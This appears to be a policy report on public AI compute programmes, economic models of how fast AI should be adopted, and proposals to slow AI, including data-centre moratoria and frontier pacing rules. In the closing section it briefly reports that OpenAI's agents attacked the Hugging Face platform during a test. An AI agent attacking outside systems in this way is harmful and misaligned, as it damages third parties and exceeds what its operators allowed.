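Apertus was far behind the frontier in training compute when Swiss public institutions released it in September 2025. Grok 4, released two months earlier, had used about 74 times as much. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, it would have passed Apertus's level around the end of 2022. A fairer comparison is with Meta's mid-sized Llama 3 70B, which has the same number of parameters and took about as many GPU-hours to train. Meta released that model in April 2024, about a year and a half before Apertus.

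Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus was the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual tests and beat some open-weight models whose developers keep their data private. The comparison with fully open models is easier to win because few organisations publish everything. Apertus handles only text, and its developers warn users to test it further before relying on it. Test scores don't measure how many people will choose it over a free model from Meta or a Chinese company.

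The Swiss team also did things that companies have little commercial reason to do. Its training text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. The team left out websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to copy them, and also removed copies of those sites that others had made years earlier. It used a training method meant to stop the model from reciting its sources, and found that the method worked even for passages repeated 128 times during training. Other researchers can check these claims because the team published the training code, the scripts that rebuild the dataset, and copies of the model from different stages of training.

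Running Apertus took a great deal of specialist work. Coles and colleagues describe problems that a buyer of chips might not expect:

- When the team checked millions of websites' copying rules, the traffic looked like a cyberattack to internet providers, which could have blocked the centre's addresses and cut off its other users.
- Converting the text into tokens took only about 60 machine-hours in the final version, but slowed the shared storage for everyone else.
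- Reading the 63 terabytes of training data from ordinary disks made the training speed fluctuate, so staff moved the data to faster drives.
- One of the model's mathematical functions was incompatible with some versions of the software, so engineers wrote new low-level code for it and then made that code run about 20% faster.

The technical report credits about 100 people. Engineers from Nvidia and HPE, which built the supercomputer, helped write the account of the work. Much of what they learned will make later models easier to train.

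### India's many smaller grants

India had granted 9.3 million GPU-hours by August 2026, barely more than the 9 million that the Apertus 1.5 project alone received. The average Indian grant, about 39,000 hours, is half of what AI Singapore used to adapt Llama. If the chips are H100s running at 40% of peak throughput, the average grant provides about 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to train a model with 22 billion parameters under the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter.

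Even if the government had given all of those hours to a single developer, the resulting training run would have reached only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice as much as Apertus used and about 1/37 of Grok 4's total. If the companies building national models received separate allocations, the largest of those models would be closer to the frontier than the published total suggests.

The 9.3 million figure counts hours granted, and users may not run all of them. India's selection of 20 model proposals also measures activity rather than results. To judge the finished models, outsiders would need the training compute, the number of training tokens, and results on tests that anyone can repeat, all of which the Apertus team published for its own work.

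### Where the money goes

Chips and servers account for most of the cost of building an AI data centre, so most of the public money spent on one goes to Nvidia and other hardware companies. To stop this spending from strengthening the dominant companies, Davies and Vipra recommend keeping industry lobbyists away from decisions about public compute, attaching conditions to its use, and combining it with other measures against market concentration.

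How much this matters depends on the purpose of the programme. If a government wants better research, paying Nvidia is an ordinary expense, like paying a microscope maker. Training MIST on Nvidia's chips did not make it less useful. If the government wants independence from foreign technology companies, the objection is much more serious, because its purchases add to those companies' revenue and its grants lead more researchers to learn their software.

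Public machines also go out of date quickly. Summit, which had more than 27,500 GPUs, was due to close nine months after the NAIRR pilot began. The remaining federal machines still include 472 V100s, a model that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

Older chips are still useful for smaller jobs. Michael and Middelkoop give the example of a course in which 150 students each need 20 hours on half an A100 for their final project. The class needs 3,000 hours in total, and the hours Apertus used would cover 2,000 such classes. Once a government has paid for a machine, running it another year costs only electricity, repairs and staff. A new machine eventually becomes cheaper to run for the same work, but this happens later for a programme that mainly teaches students than for one that trains large models.

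Skilled people may be harder to get than chips. Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* argues that workforce is the biggest obstacle to an American government effort in AI. Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing and now works in AI infrastructure, says that offering more money won't solve the problem alone. Public employers would also need a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people, and Lockwood expects talent to keep moving to companies until they have all three. Similarly, in a survey from Stanford's AI Index cited by Voltage Park, 51% of organisations said gaps in knowledge and training stopped them from adopting responsible AI measures, compared with 45% that named limited resources or budgets.

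Apertus is evidence both for and against Lockwood's view. Its engineers' account confirms that a large training run needs rare skills, but a public centre and two universities found people who had them. They could offer researchers an unusually large machine and the freedom to publish, which partly makes up for lower pay. Lockwood was also criticising a more ambitious plan, under which the American government would build its own AI industry from chips to applications. Lockwood praises NSF and the Department of Energy for working with private suppliers, much as the Swiss centre did with Nvidia and HPE. The lesson for ordinary programmes is to budget for support staff as well as hardware.

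*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, objects to subsidies on different grounds, arguing that governments shouldn't spend scarce public funds on such a lucrative industry. America's biggest technology companies were on course to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, so most subsidies would be too small to change their plans. In the paper's financial model, a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Typical state tax breaks add $338 million, while a one-year delay takes away about $550 million. A government that wants more data centres would therefore do better to speed up permits and grid connections, which costs taxpayers much less.

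This is a good argument against paying commercial developers to build, but not against computing grants for university research. It applies partly to Europe's gigafactories, which are meant to serve companies as well as researchers. The gigafactories have also been slow. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in hosting them, while OpenAI's new data centre in Texas was receiving its first chips. By December, the Texas site was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200s. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that construction of the gigafactories had not begun.

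## Economic models of how fast AI should be adopted

Delays like those of the gigafactories harm a country only if using AI sooner is better than using it later. Since 2023, economists have built mathematical models to study whether it is. Most of these models concern the adoption of AI rather than the training of new systems. Their results differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about whether a sector can stop using AI once it starts, and about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

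### A technology that might prove disastrous

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors that all start with an old technology. Any sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. They call the discovery of such uses a disaster. After a disaster, every sector still using the new technology suffers damage each year, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but the longer the economy goes without one, the less likely it is that one ever will.

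They then work out when a planner who cares about total output, minus damage, would let each sector switch. The answer depends on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Q_O, Q_N | Quality of the old and new technologies | 1 and 1.5 |
| q | The quality gap, log(Q_N/Q_O), so that e^(−q) = Q_O/Q_N | e^(−q) = 0.67 |
| α | How well the new technology suits a sector, whose yearly output from it is αQ_N | 1 |
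| g_O, g_N | Yearly growth of the old and new technologies | 1% and 3% |
| ρ | Discount rate, the yearly rate at which future output loses value | 5% |
| μ | Current probability that the technology is disastrous | 0.2 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is one | 0.1 |
| η | Probability that a sector using the technology cannot switch back | 0.5 |
| δ | A sector's damage rate: after a disaster it loses δQ_N a year | Differs by sector |
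| L | The damage rate below which a sector should switch | To be found |

In this example, switching to the technology raises a sector's yearly output from 1 to 1.5. The chance of a disaster in the coming year is μλ, or 2%, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back if one happened. A sector using the technology therefore has a 1% chance each year of being stuck with it after a disaster.

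A trapped sector loses its old output for good. That output grows at 1% and the planner discounts it at 5%, so it is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.01) = 25 today. The sector also suffers damage that exceeds the new technology's output. This excess is 1.5 × (δ − 1) a year and grows at 3%, so its value today is 1.5 × (δ − 1)/(0.05 − 0.03), or 75 × (δ − 1). Switching is worthwhile if a 1% chance of losing both amounts means an expected loss of less than 0.5, so together they must be less than 50. They reach 50 when δ is 1.33.

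The general rule comes from the same comparison. A sector should switch only if its damage rate is below L, where

(L − α)/(ρ − g_N) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 33.3 − 16.7 = 16.7. Multiplying this by ρ − g_N = 0.02 and adding α gives L = 1.33.

If the new technology grows at 4% instead of 3%, L falls to 1.17, so fewer sectors should switch. Damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth doubles the present value of a trapped sector's excess damage. Faster growth also makes the technology more valuable, but most of that value lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it.

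If μ falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while g_N stays at 3%, L rises to 2. If damage rates are spread evenly between 1 and 5, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the share of sectors that should switch then rises from 8% to 25%. With λ at 0.1, μ would halve after about eight years without a disaster. The new technology's lead would also have grown by then, which raises the share to about 36%.

Higher productivity alone can't make the new technology's benefits outweigh the risk of disaster, because the potential damage grows in proportion to productivity. While μ is 0.2, L stays below 3 however productive the technology is.

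Adoption is very slow under Acemoglu and Lensman's own parameter values. They set g_O at 2%, ρ at 4% and η at 0.5, and assume that any disaster arrives after 20 years on average. The two technologies start out equally good. They set μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms too. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Solving their rule year by year shows that no sector should switch for the first 18 years in the slower case or the first nine in the faster one. Adoption of a faster-growing technology therefore starts sooner, because the technology soon outperforms the old one, but takes longer to reach the most dangerous sectors.

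These figures depend on the pessimistic assumption that AI adds 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points to growth but could cause permanent damage worth up to five times a sector's output. For sectors where the damage would be smaller than output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies faster adoption, though gradual adoption can still be best. They also stress that the parameters are highly uncertain. The model is therefore more useful for showing which facts matter than for setting a timetable.

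### Why firms may move too fast

Firms usually bear only part of the damage they cause, so they switch too early. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm counts only the square root of its sector's damage rate, so a true rate of 4 counts as 2. When L is 2, a planner would let 25% of sectors switch, but firms would switch in 75% of sectors.

A tax can correct this if it equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. In the example where μ has fallen to 0.1, a sector with a damage rate of 4 would pay half of everything it produces with the new technology. The government would have to set a different rate for each sector, which would require knowing a great deal about each one.

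A single tax rate for all sectors would slow adoption but could not change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media platform that profits from disinformation while democracy suffers. It might be among the first to adopt the technology when it should be among the last. They suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors can use the technology freely and the others have to wait until a set date. Their model therefore supports delays in particular sectors more strongly than a general slowdown. It takes the new technology's growth as given, so it offers no direct case for slowing the training of models.

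### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the technology's danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use it. Gans (2025) replies in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that some harms show up only when people use AI, so faster adoption also means learning about those harms faster.

Gans's model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and causes damage d if the technology turns out to be harmful. Half as much adoption brings half the benefit and half the damage, but only half the chance of discovering a harm before the second period. A discount factor, β, converts second-period payoffs into first-period ones. Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9.

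Without any learning, adoption pays if b is greater than μd, which means a chance of harm below 25%.

Now suppose that adoption teaches and is reversible. Full adoption earns 1 − 4μ on average in the first period and reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is harmful, everyone stops using it and the second period brings nothing. If it is safe, which has a probability of 1 − μ, the second period brings 1, worth 0.9 today. The total is

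1 − 4μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ) = 1.9 − 4.9μ

This is positive if μ is below 1.9/4.9, or 39%. At a 30% chance of harm, for instance, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second. The general formula for the limit is (1 + β)b/(d + βb). Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 61%, but the draft's own payoffs give a large expected loss at that level of risk.

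Much more caution is warranted if adoption is irreversible. The last small part of the economy to adopt in the first period gains an average of 1 − 4μ per unit of adoption by not waiting. But if the technology proves harmful, it loses a further 3 in the second period, worth 2.7 today, which it could have avoided by waiting. Full adoption is therefore worthwhile only if 1 − 4μ is at least 2.7μ, which means the probability of harm, μ, can be at most 1/6.7, or about 15%.

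When the chance of harm is above 15%, it is best to start by adopting AI in only part of the economy. That part is about 69% of the economy at a 20% chance of harm and half at 25%. A smaller trial is still worthwhile up to about 29%, although a planner who could learn nothing from it would adopt nothing above 25%. Learning by use therefore makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one more willing to adopt.

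The table shows how learning changes first-period adoption in Gans's model. An optimist is someone who would adopt even without learning anything.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows only in use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a mild pessimist |
| Tests can reveal harm without use | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

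### What a delay has to teach

The payoffs also show how good tests must be for a delay to be worthwhile. Suppose adoption is irreversible and has a 20% chance of causing harm. Adopting everywhere at once is then worth 0.38. Society could instead wait one period while laboratories run tests, then adopt unless the tests find harm. Waiting is worth 0.45 if the tests would detect a real harm half the time, but only 0.18 if they can detect nothing. The tests must catch at least 37% of real harms for waiting to beat immediate full adoption.

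Pausing AI adoption without doing useful research reduces output while producing very little knowledge. Giving public compute to people who test AI for harm could make a delay more valuable, so wider access for researchers and slower adoption elsewhere can support each other.

How much tests can find depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A school trial lasting one term might show that students who use a chatbot lose motivation, but miss the benefit of years of personal tutoring. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument in the journal Economic Policy, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without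 real use.

Other dangers do show up in tests, including the hacking abilities of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted in spring 2026. It would make no sense to release such a model to everyone just to see how attackers would use it. Gans's argument is therefore stronger for AI use in classrooms and offices than for models with dangerous abilities, and it doesn't apply to a catastrophe so large that nobody could use what was learned from it.

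In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. Gans doesn't recommend adopting everything as fast as possible.

### Whether adoption can be undone

Reversibility has a very large effect in both models. In the first worked example above, half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back after a disaster, and 8% of sectors should adopt. If a tenth could not switch back, L would rise from 1.33 to 4 and the share that should adopt to 75%. If none could switch back, no sector should adopt yet. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the figure of one half for illustration rather than estimating it from data.

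Governments and firms can influence how reversible AI adoption is. A hospital that keeps enough radiologists to work without its AI system can turn the system off, while one that has dismissed them may need years to train replacements. Contracts that let a public office take its data when it leaves a vendor also make adoption easier to reverse.

The risks of adopting AI also depend on how users get access to it, so two countries with equal numbers of AI users could face quite different risks. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own machines, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. However, an open-weight model can make an individual user less dependent on a supplier, so a firm may find it easier to stop using one, even though society cannot reverse its release.

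In Gans's reversible case, better defences that cut the damage, d, from 4 to 3 would also raise the acceptable chance of harm from 39% to 49%.

Neither model is well suited to a technology that keeps changing. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that AI is either disastrous or not from the beginning, so every safe year is evidence about all its later forms. But a school's good experience with one chatbot is weak evidence about a later system that can act on its own. With frontier training runs growing fivefold a year, eight safe years would mostly be evidence about much weaker models. Society would become confident too quickly, unless it also learned general methods for making AI safe.

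### Regulators who know less than developers

Later models drop the assumption that regulators and developers know and believe the same things. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a company that learns privately about a technology as it develops it, and a regulator that doesn't know what the company might discover. The company also wants to develop the technology further than the regulator would like, perhaps because other people bear some of the harm.

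The two economists identify weak optimism as the danger. Each stage that passes without an accident makes the company slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough to satisfy the regulator if it had the same information. A tax that rises steadily with development can fail very badly in this situation. They show that a fixed entry fee followed by a hard limit gives the best guaranteed result. Below the limit, the company pays nothing extra for going further, so it has a strong incentive to stop if it receives bad news.

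*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together, with wider use revealing some harms and others appearing only with time. It also assumes that the technology can't be scaled back. Its solution is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the technology can spread in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The company is free to go more slowly. For example, a health ministry might allow a diagnostic system in up to 5% of hospitals in the first year, and in up to 20% in the second if patients do well.

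They prove that this policy gives the best result in the worst case, whatever the company learns and however strongly it favours expansion. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never want to abandon later. The proof supports a type of rule but not any particular limit, so a regulator would still have to judge the likely benefits and harms to set one. A rule that is best in the worst case may be too strict in ordinary cases.

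Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider developers who are more optimistic than the rest of society. A tax on actual damage won't restrain a developer who expects to cause none. A tax on expected damage works only if the regulator knows what the developer believes, and the developer can reduce the tax by pretending to be worried. The economists propose a two-step rule. The regulator first either permits release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. If there is a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the model widely.

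In their model, the first few users in a trial provide the most information. Under one version of their formula, a trial with 1% of the users needed to guarantee an answer still has a 10% chance of producing one. They cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a developer choosing on its own to run such a trial. They assume that a developer can withdraw a released model, which is realistic for a hosted service but not for published weights.

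### How much risk is worth taking

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is risk-neutral, meaning that a sure loss of $1 is as bad as a 1% chance of losing $100. Most people are more cautious than that about large losses. They also value an extra dollar less as they get richer, which reduces the benefit of rapid growth.

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers AI that greatly speeds up growth but has a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Over 40 years, that adds up to a 33% chance of extinction. People with logarithmic preferences, who value every doubling of income equally, would accept about this much risk in return for consuming 50 times as much.

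Jones finds that far more caution is warranted when a standard measure of risk aversion is 2 or more, compared with 1 for logarithmic preferences. A simplified example is a one-off gamble between consuming 50 times as much and extinction, where extinction has a value of 0 and life at today's consumption has a value of 8. With logarithmic preferences, the extra consumption adds the logarithm of 50, or 3.9, for a total of 11.9. People would accept a chance of extinction up to 3.9/11.9, or 33%. With risk aversion of 2, the extra consumption adds only 1 − 1/50, or 0.98, and the acceptable risk falls to 11%. Even unlimited consumption would add only 1, so no amount of growth could justify a risk much above 11%.

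How fast AI should be adopted depends on how people weigh wealth against survival, so economists can't settle the question with better forecasts of AI. The answer could also vary between countries. If extra income is worth more to poor people, a poor country has more to gain from early adoption than a rich one facing the same risk.

### More than one decision-maker

The models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans have a single planner, but countries and companies choose separately. A country that delays gives up the benefits of AI and avoids only the damage that comes from its own use. Delay can keep its students from learning less and lets it watch what happens in countries that adopt sooner, but gives it little protection against cyberattacks from abroad. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Lian and Schaab (2026) on how competition between countries affects their incentives to regulate.

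Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company wants to win the commercial prize but bears only part of the risk its speed creates. In the model, the race takes 18 months. A common limit on the share of compute spent on research would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

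Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until the model produced the assumed speed. The model therefore illustrates how racing could work but doesn't estimate the real danger. Its more useful result is that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

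Delay helps in Gan's model because safety research continues during it. If that research did nothing to reduce the danger, slower progress could lengthen the time people are exposed to dangerous systems. Gans's point about pauses in adoption applies to the frontier for the same reason.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all immediately published what they learn about new capabilities, since none could then get ahead. Real companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. The result still shows that wider access to knowledge doesn't necessarily speed up a race between the companies that share it.

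### How fast people are adopting AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that improvements in AI quickly lead to social change. In a guide to their argument in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which happens slowly even if models improve fast. However good the model is, companies first have to turn it into a useful product, users then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. In a presentation for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects transformative effects to take decades and recommends that governments promote the spread of AI and become better at coping with harm.

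Firms can also have good financial reasons to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a business's choice between deploying AI now, paying for a small pilot, and doing nothing yet. A firm that deploys now may benefit from only part of later progress. If its system captures 40% of any improvement, and the best available AI goes from 10 to 20 on some scale, the firm's system reaches only 14. A pilot costs less, teaches the firm how to use AI and leaves it free to commit later. Rapid improvement in AI could therefore lead firms to adopt it slowly, even without regulation.

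Figures for individual use are very different. ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch, faster than any earlier technology, according to a report cited in Gans's draft. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that it had more than 800 million weekly users. In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), OpenAI put weekly users across all its products at 1.2 billion, about one person in seven worldwide, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, no sector should have switched by then.

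User counts are a poor measure of how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly any ChatGPT users had tried its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, nearly a year after their release. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This supports their view that habits slow adoption, but it also shows that a product change can remove such an obstacle very quickly.

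The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has adopted AI heavily without replacing its radiologists wholesale. It uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, according to Prospect. It also employs 55% more radiologists than it did when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them. Mayo's experience may not apply elsewhere, but the clinic has kept the staff it would need if its AI systems turned out to be harmful.

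In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption means switching a whole sector's production to the new technology, and the danger is that the sector may be unable to switch back. Asking ChatGPT for a recipe involves no such commitment, so the user figures don't prove that adoption is already too fast. A better measure would be how many organisations could still do their work if they had to turn their AI systems off.

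Slow adoption wouldn't guarantee that AI reaches the safest sectors first either. Students can start using a free chatbot in an afternoon, but a hospital may spend years buying and approving a diagnostic system. The speed depends on price, habit and existing rules, and the sectors where these obstacles are weakest are not necessarily the ones where AI would do the least harm.

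## Proposals to slow AI and their effect on access

Any policy that slows AI delays some people more than others. A ban on new data centres could stop a university from building a computer long before it limits the largest companies' training runs, while a rule for frontier developers may affect almost no one else. Much depends on the size of site a ban covers and whether it exempts research.

### A federal ban on new data centres

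In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres across the United States. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* goes well beyond electricity bills and noise, and its findings cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out" and the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The sponsors say they want to give democracy time to catch up with the technology (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, press release, 2026).

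A site counts as an AI data centre under the bill if it passes either of these tests:

- Someone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", however little power it draws.
- It can draw more than 20 megawatts, and it either supplies 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack of servers or cools individual components with liquid.

Neighbouring buildings under the same control count as one site. The bill doesn't define "at scale", and it has no exemption for governments or universities. The 20-megawatt test isn't limited to AI, so it would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer used only for weather forecasting.

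Most university machines are too small to meet the 20-megawatt test. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity for the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 20 megawatts can run about 18,000 H100s. The true number is somewhat lower, because many of OpenAI's chips are newer and more efficient than H100s. Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips and the main part of Switzerland's Alps has 10,752, so an American machine of either size would fall below the limit. It would probably still count as an AI data centre, since training a model like Apertus on 4,096 chips looks like developing AI at scale.

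Under the bill, construction may not "commence or proceed", so a university paid by the National Science Foundation to build a copy of Isambard-AI could not start work, and would have to stop if the building were already half finished. The bill also forbids upgrades to existing AI data centres, so a university whose cluster was covered could keep running it but not replace its chips. If chip performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, after three years the cluster's purchase price would buy more than three times as much computing as the cluster provided.

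The university's problems would continue after the moratorium. The moratorium ends only when Congress has passed laws that meet a list of conditions, and one of those laws must expressly end it. The conditions include federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, a way to share the companies' wealth with the public, and a local veto over new data centres. New sites must create union jobs without raising consumers' bills or harming the environment. They also cannot receive government subsidies for construction, upgrading or operation.

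A federal grant for a university's own machine looks much like a subsidy. A national laboratory that bought a machine from its own budget would have a better case that it had received no subsidy, because the government would be buying equipment for itself, but the bill doesn't define "subsidy". It also requires the Energy Department to publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre, with a certificate that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidies. A university centre that runs on public grants could not truthfully provide one. Congress could later relax these conditions, but supporters of public compute would have to persuade it first.

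An exemption for public research would barely weaken the moratorium. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer for public research, has about 0.3% of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The largest companies could keep training bigger models for some time. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A developer using all of it for nine months at 40% of its peak speed could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 28 times the total used to train Grok 4. If frontier training runs grew fivefold a year, they would take about two years to reach that size. Companies would notice the shortage sooner because they need the same chips for experiments and customers, and a public programme that had not yet built its machine would be affected immediately.

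The bill would also affect public programmes in other countries. It would ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those it demands at home. Those laws include the bar on subsidies, so, read literally, the bill would stop American chips from going to India's subsidised pool or the European Union's publicly funded AI factories. The sponsors want to prevent a race in which countries compete to build dangerous AI or eliminate jobs, but the ban would also apply to governments that subsidise chips so that students can use them.

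The bill is unlikely to become law soon. President Trump, who would have to sign it, wants more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Lansing (2026), in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*, thinks the next Congress will very likely debate a national moratorium.

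### State and local pauses

New York has shown that a government can pause commercial data centre construction without stopping public computing projects. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, the country's first statewide data centre moratorium. It suspends state environmental permits for new or expanded data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more, until officials finish an environmental review that could take up to a year. The order exempts sites used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care. According to ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*, the order names Empire AI, the universities' shared computing consortium, as one of the exempt sites.

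The order has other gaps. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, notes that the order doesn't affect local permits or projects that need only routine state approvals. The firm suggests that developers consider whether they can shrink a project below 50 megawatts or qualify for an exemption. A site just under the limit could hold about 45,000 H100s, close to the 53,000 needed to match Grok 4's training run in nine months. A research exemption therefore needs a test of who uses the machine and for what, or companies will seek university partners mainly to get permits.

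The stricter bill on its way to Governor Hochul would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres. Dalban reports that many upstate residents and environmental campaigners want her to sign it.

Other legislatures have considered much lower thresholds. The table compares these thresholds with public machines, using figures from the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* and the rate of 1.1 kilowatts per chip. It does not account for any exemptions.

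| Threshold | Where | H100s it could power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | Virginia bill | About 900 | Two-thirds of NAIRR's H100-class chips, which five centres share |
| 5 megawatts | South Carolina bill | About 4,500 | Slightly fewer than Isambard-AI has |
| 20 megawatts | New York bill | About 18,000 | More than the main part of Alps has |
| 50 megawatts | South Dakota bill, New York order | About 45,000 | Fewer than a European gigafactory could hold |

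A threshold of 20 or 50 megawatts would leave nearly every academic machine unaffected, even without a research exemption. With a one-megawatt threshold, a state's universities could not build a serious AI cluster unless the state explicitly exempted research.

Governors have mostly avoided following New York's example. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek asked the environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. Texas has stopped connecting new data centres to its grid until the operator completes an audit, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).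 A Virginia senator proposed a three-year moratorium in October. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, backed tighter regulation in the first week of December, while campaigners argued that only a moratorium would protect vulnerable communities.

Towns and counties have acted much faster. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Lansing cites a tracker that had counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later, though the total includes ordinary regulations as well as moratoria.

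Local opposition had blocked or delayed about $64 billion of projects by August, according to an estimate from the research group Data Center Watch, cited by McGuireWoods. That is roughly a tenth of what the biggest American technology companies were due to spend on computing clusters in 2026. A company facing a local ban can also build in the next county, so these measures probably affect where data centres go more than how many companies build. A public university has less choice, because it usually wants its machine near its campus and staff.

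### Slowing the training of frontier models

People who want to slow frontier training usually concede that no company will do much of it alone. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has been signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but it doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories' reasons are that AI may soon automate AI research and that competition stops any single company or country from holding back. One signatory warned in a personal comment that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

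In a first essay on pacing, published in September, Amodei says earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be useful now because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. Amodei also cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and worries that a more capable group of agents could do far more damage.

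The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help where competition law hinders such agreements. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian governments.

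In November, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation to make much of this compulsory. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, a commentary on the plan:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
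2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
5. A company could not train or deploy models past certain levels of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

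None of this would prevent a university from running an open-weight model or training one the size of Apertus. The waiting period needn't keep a new model from customers either, because it restricts only the model's use in making future frontier models more capable. A hospital or a school could use the model during that period. The rules could still delay users' access if testing took a long time or the government blocked a release.

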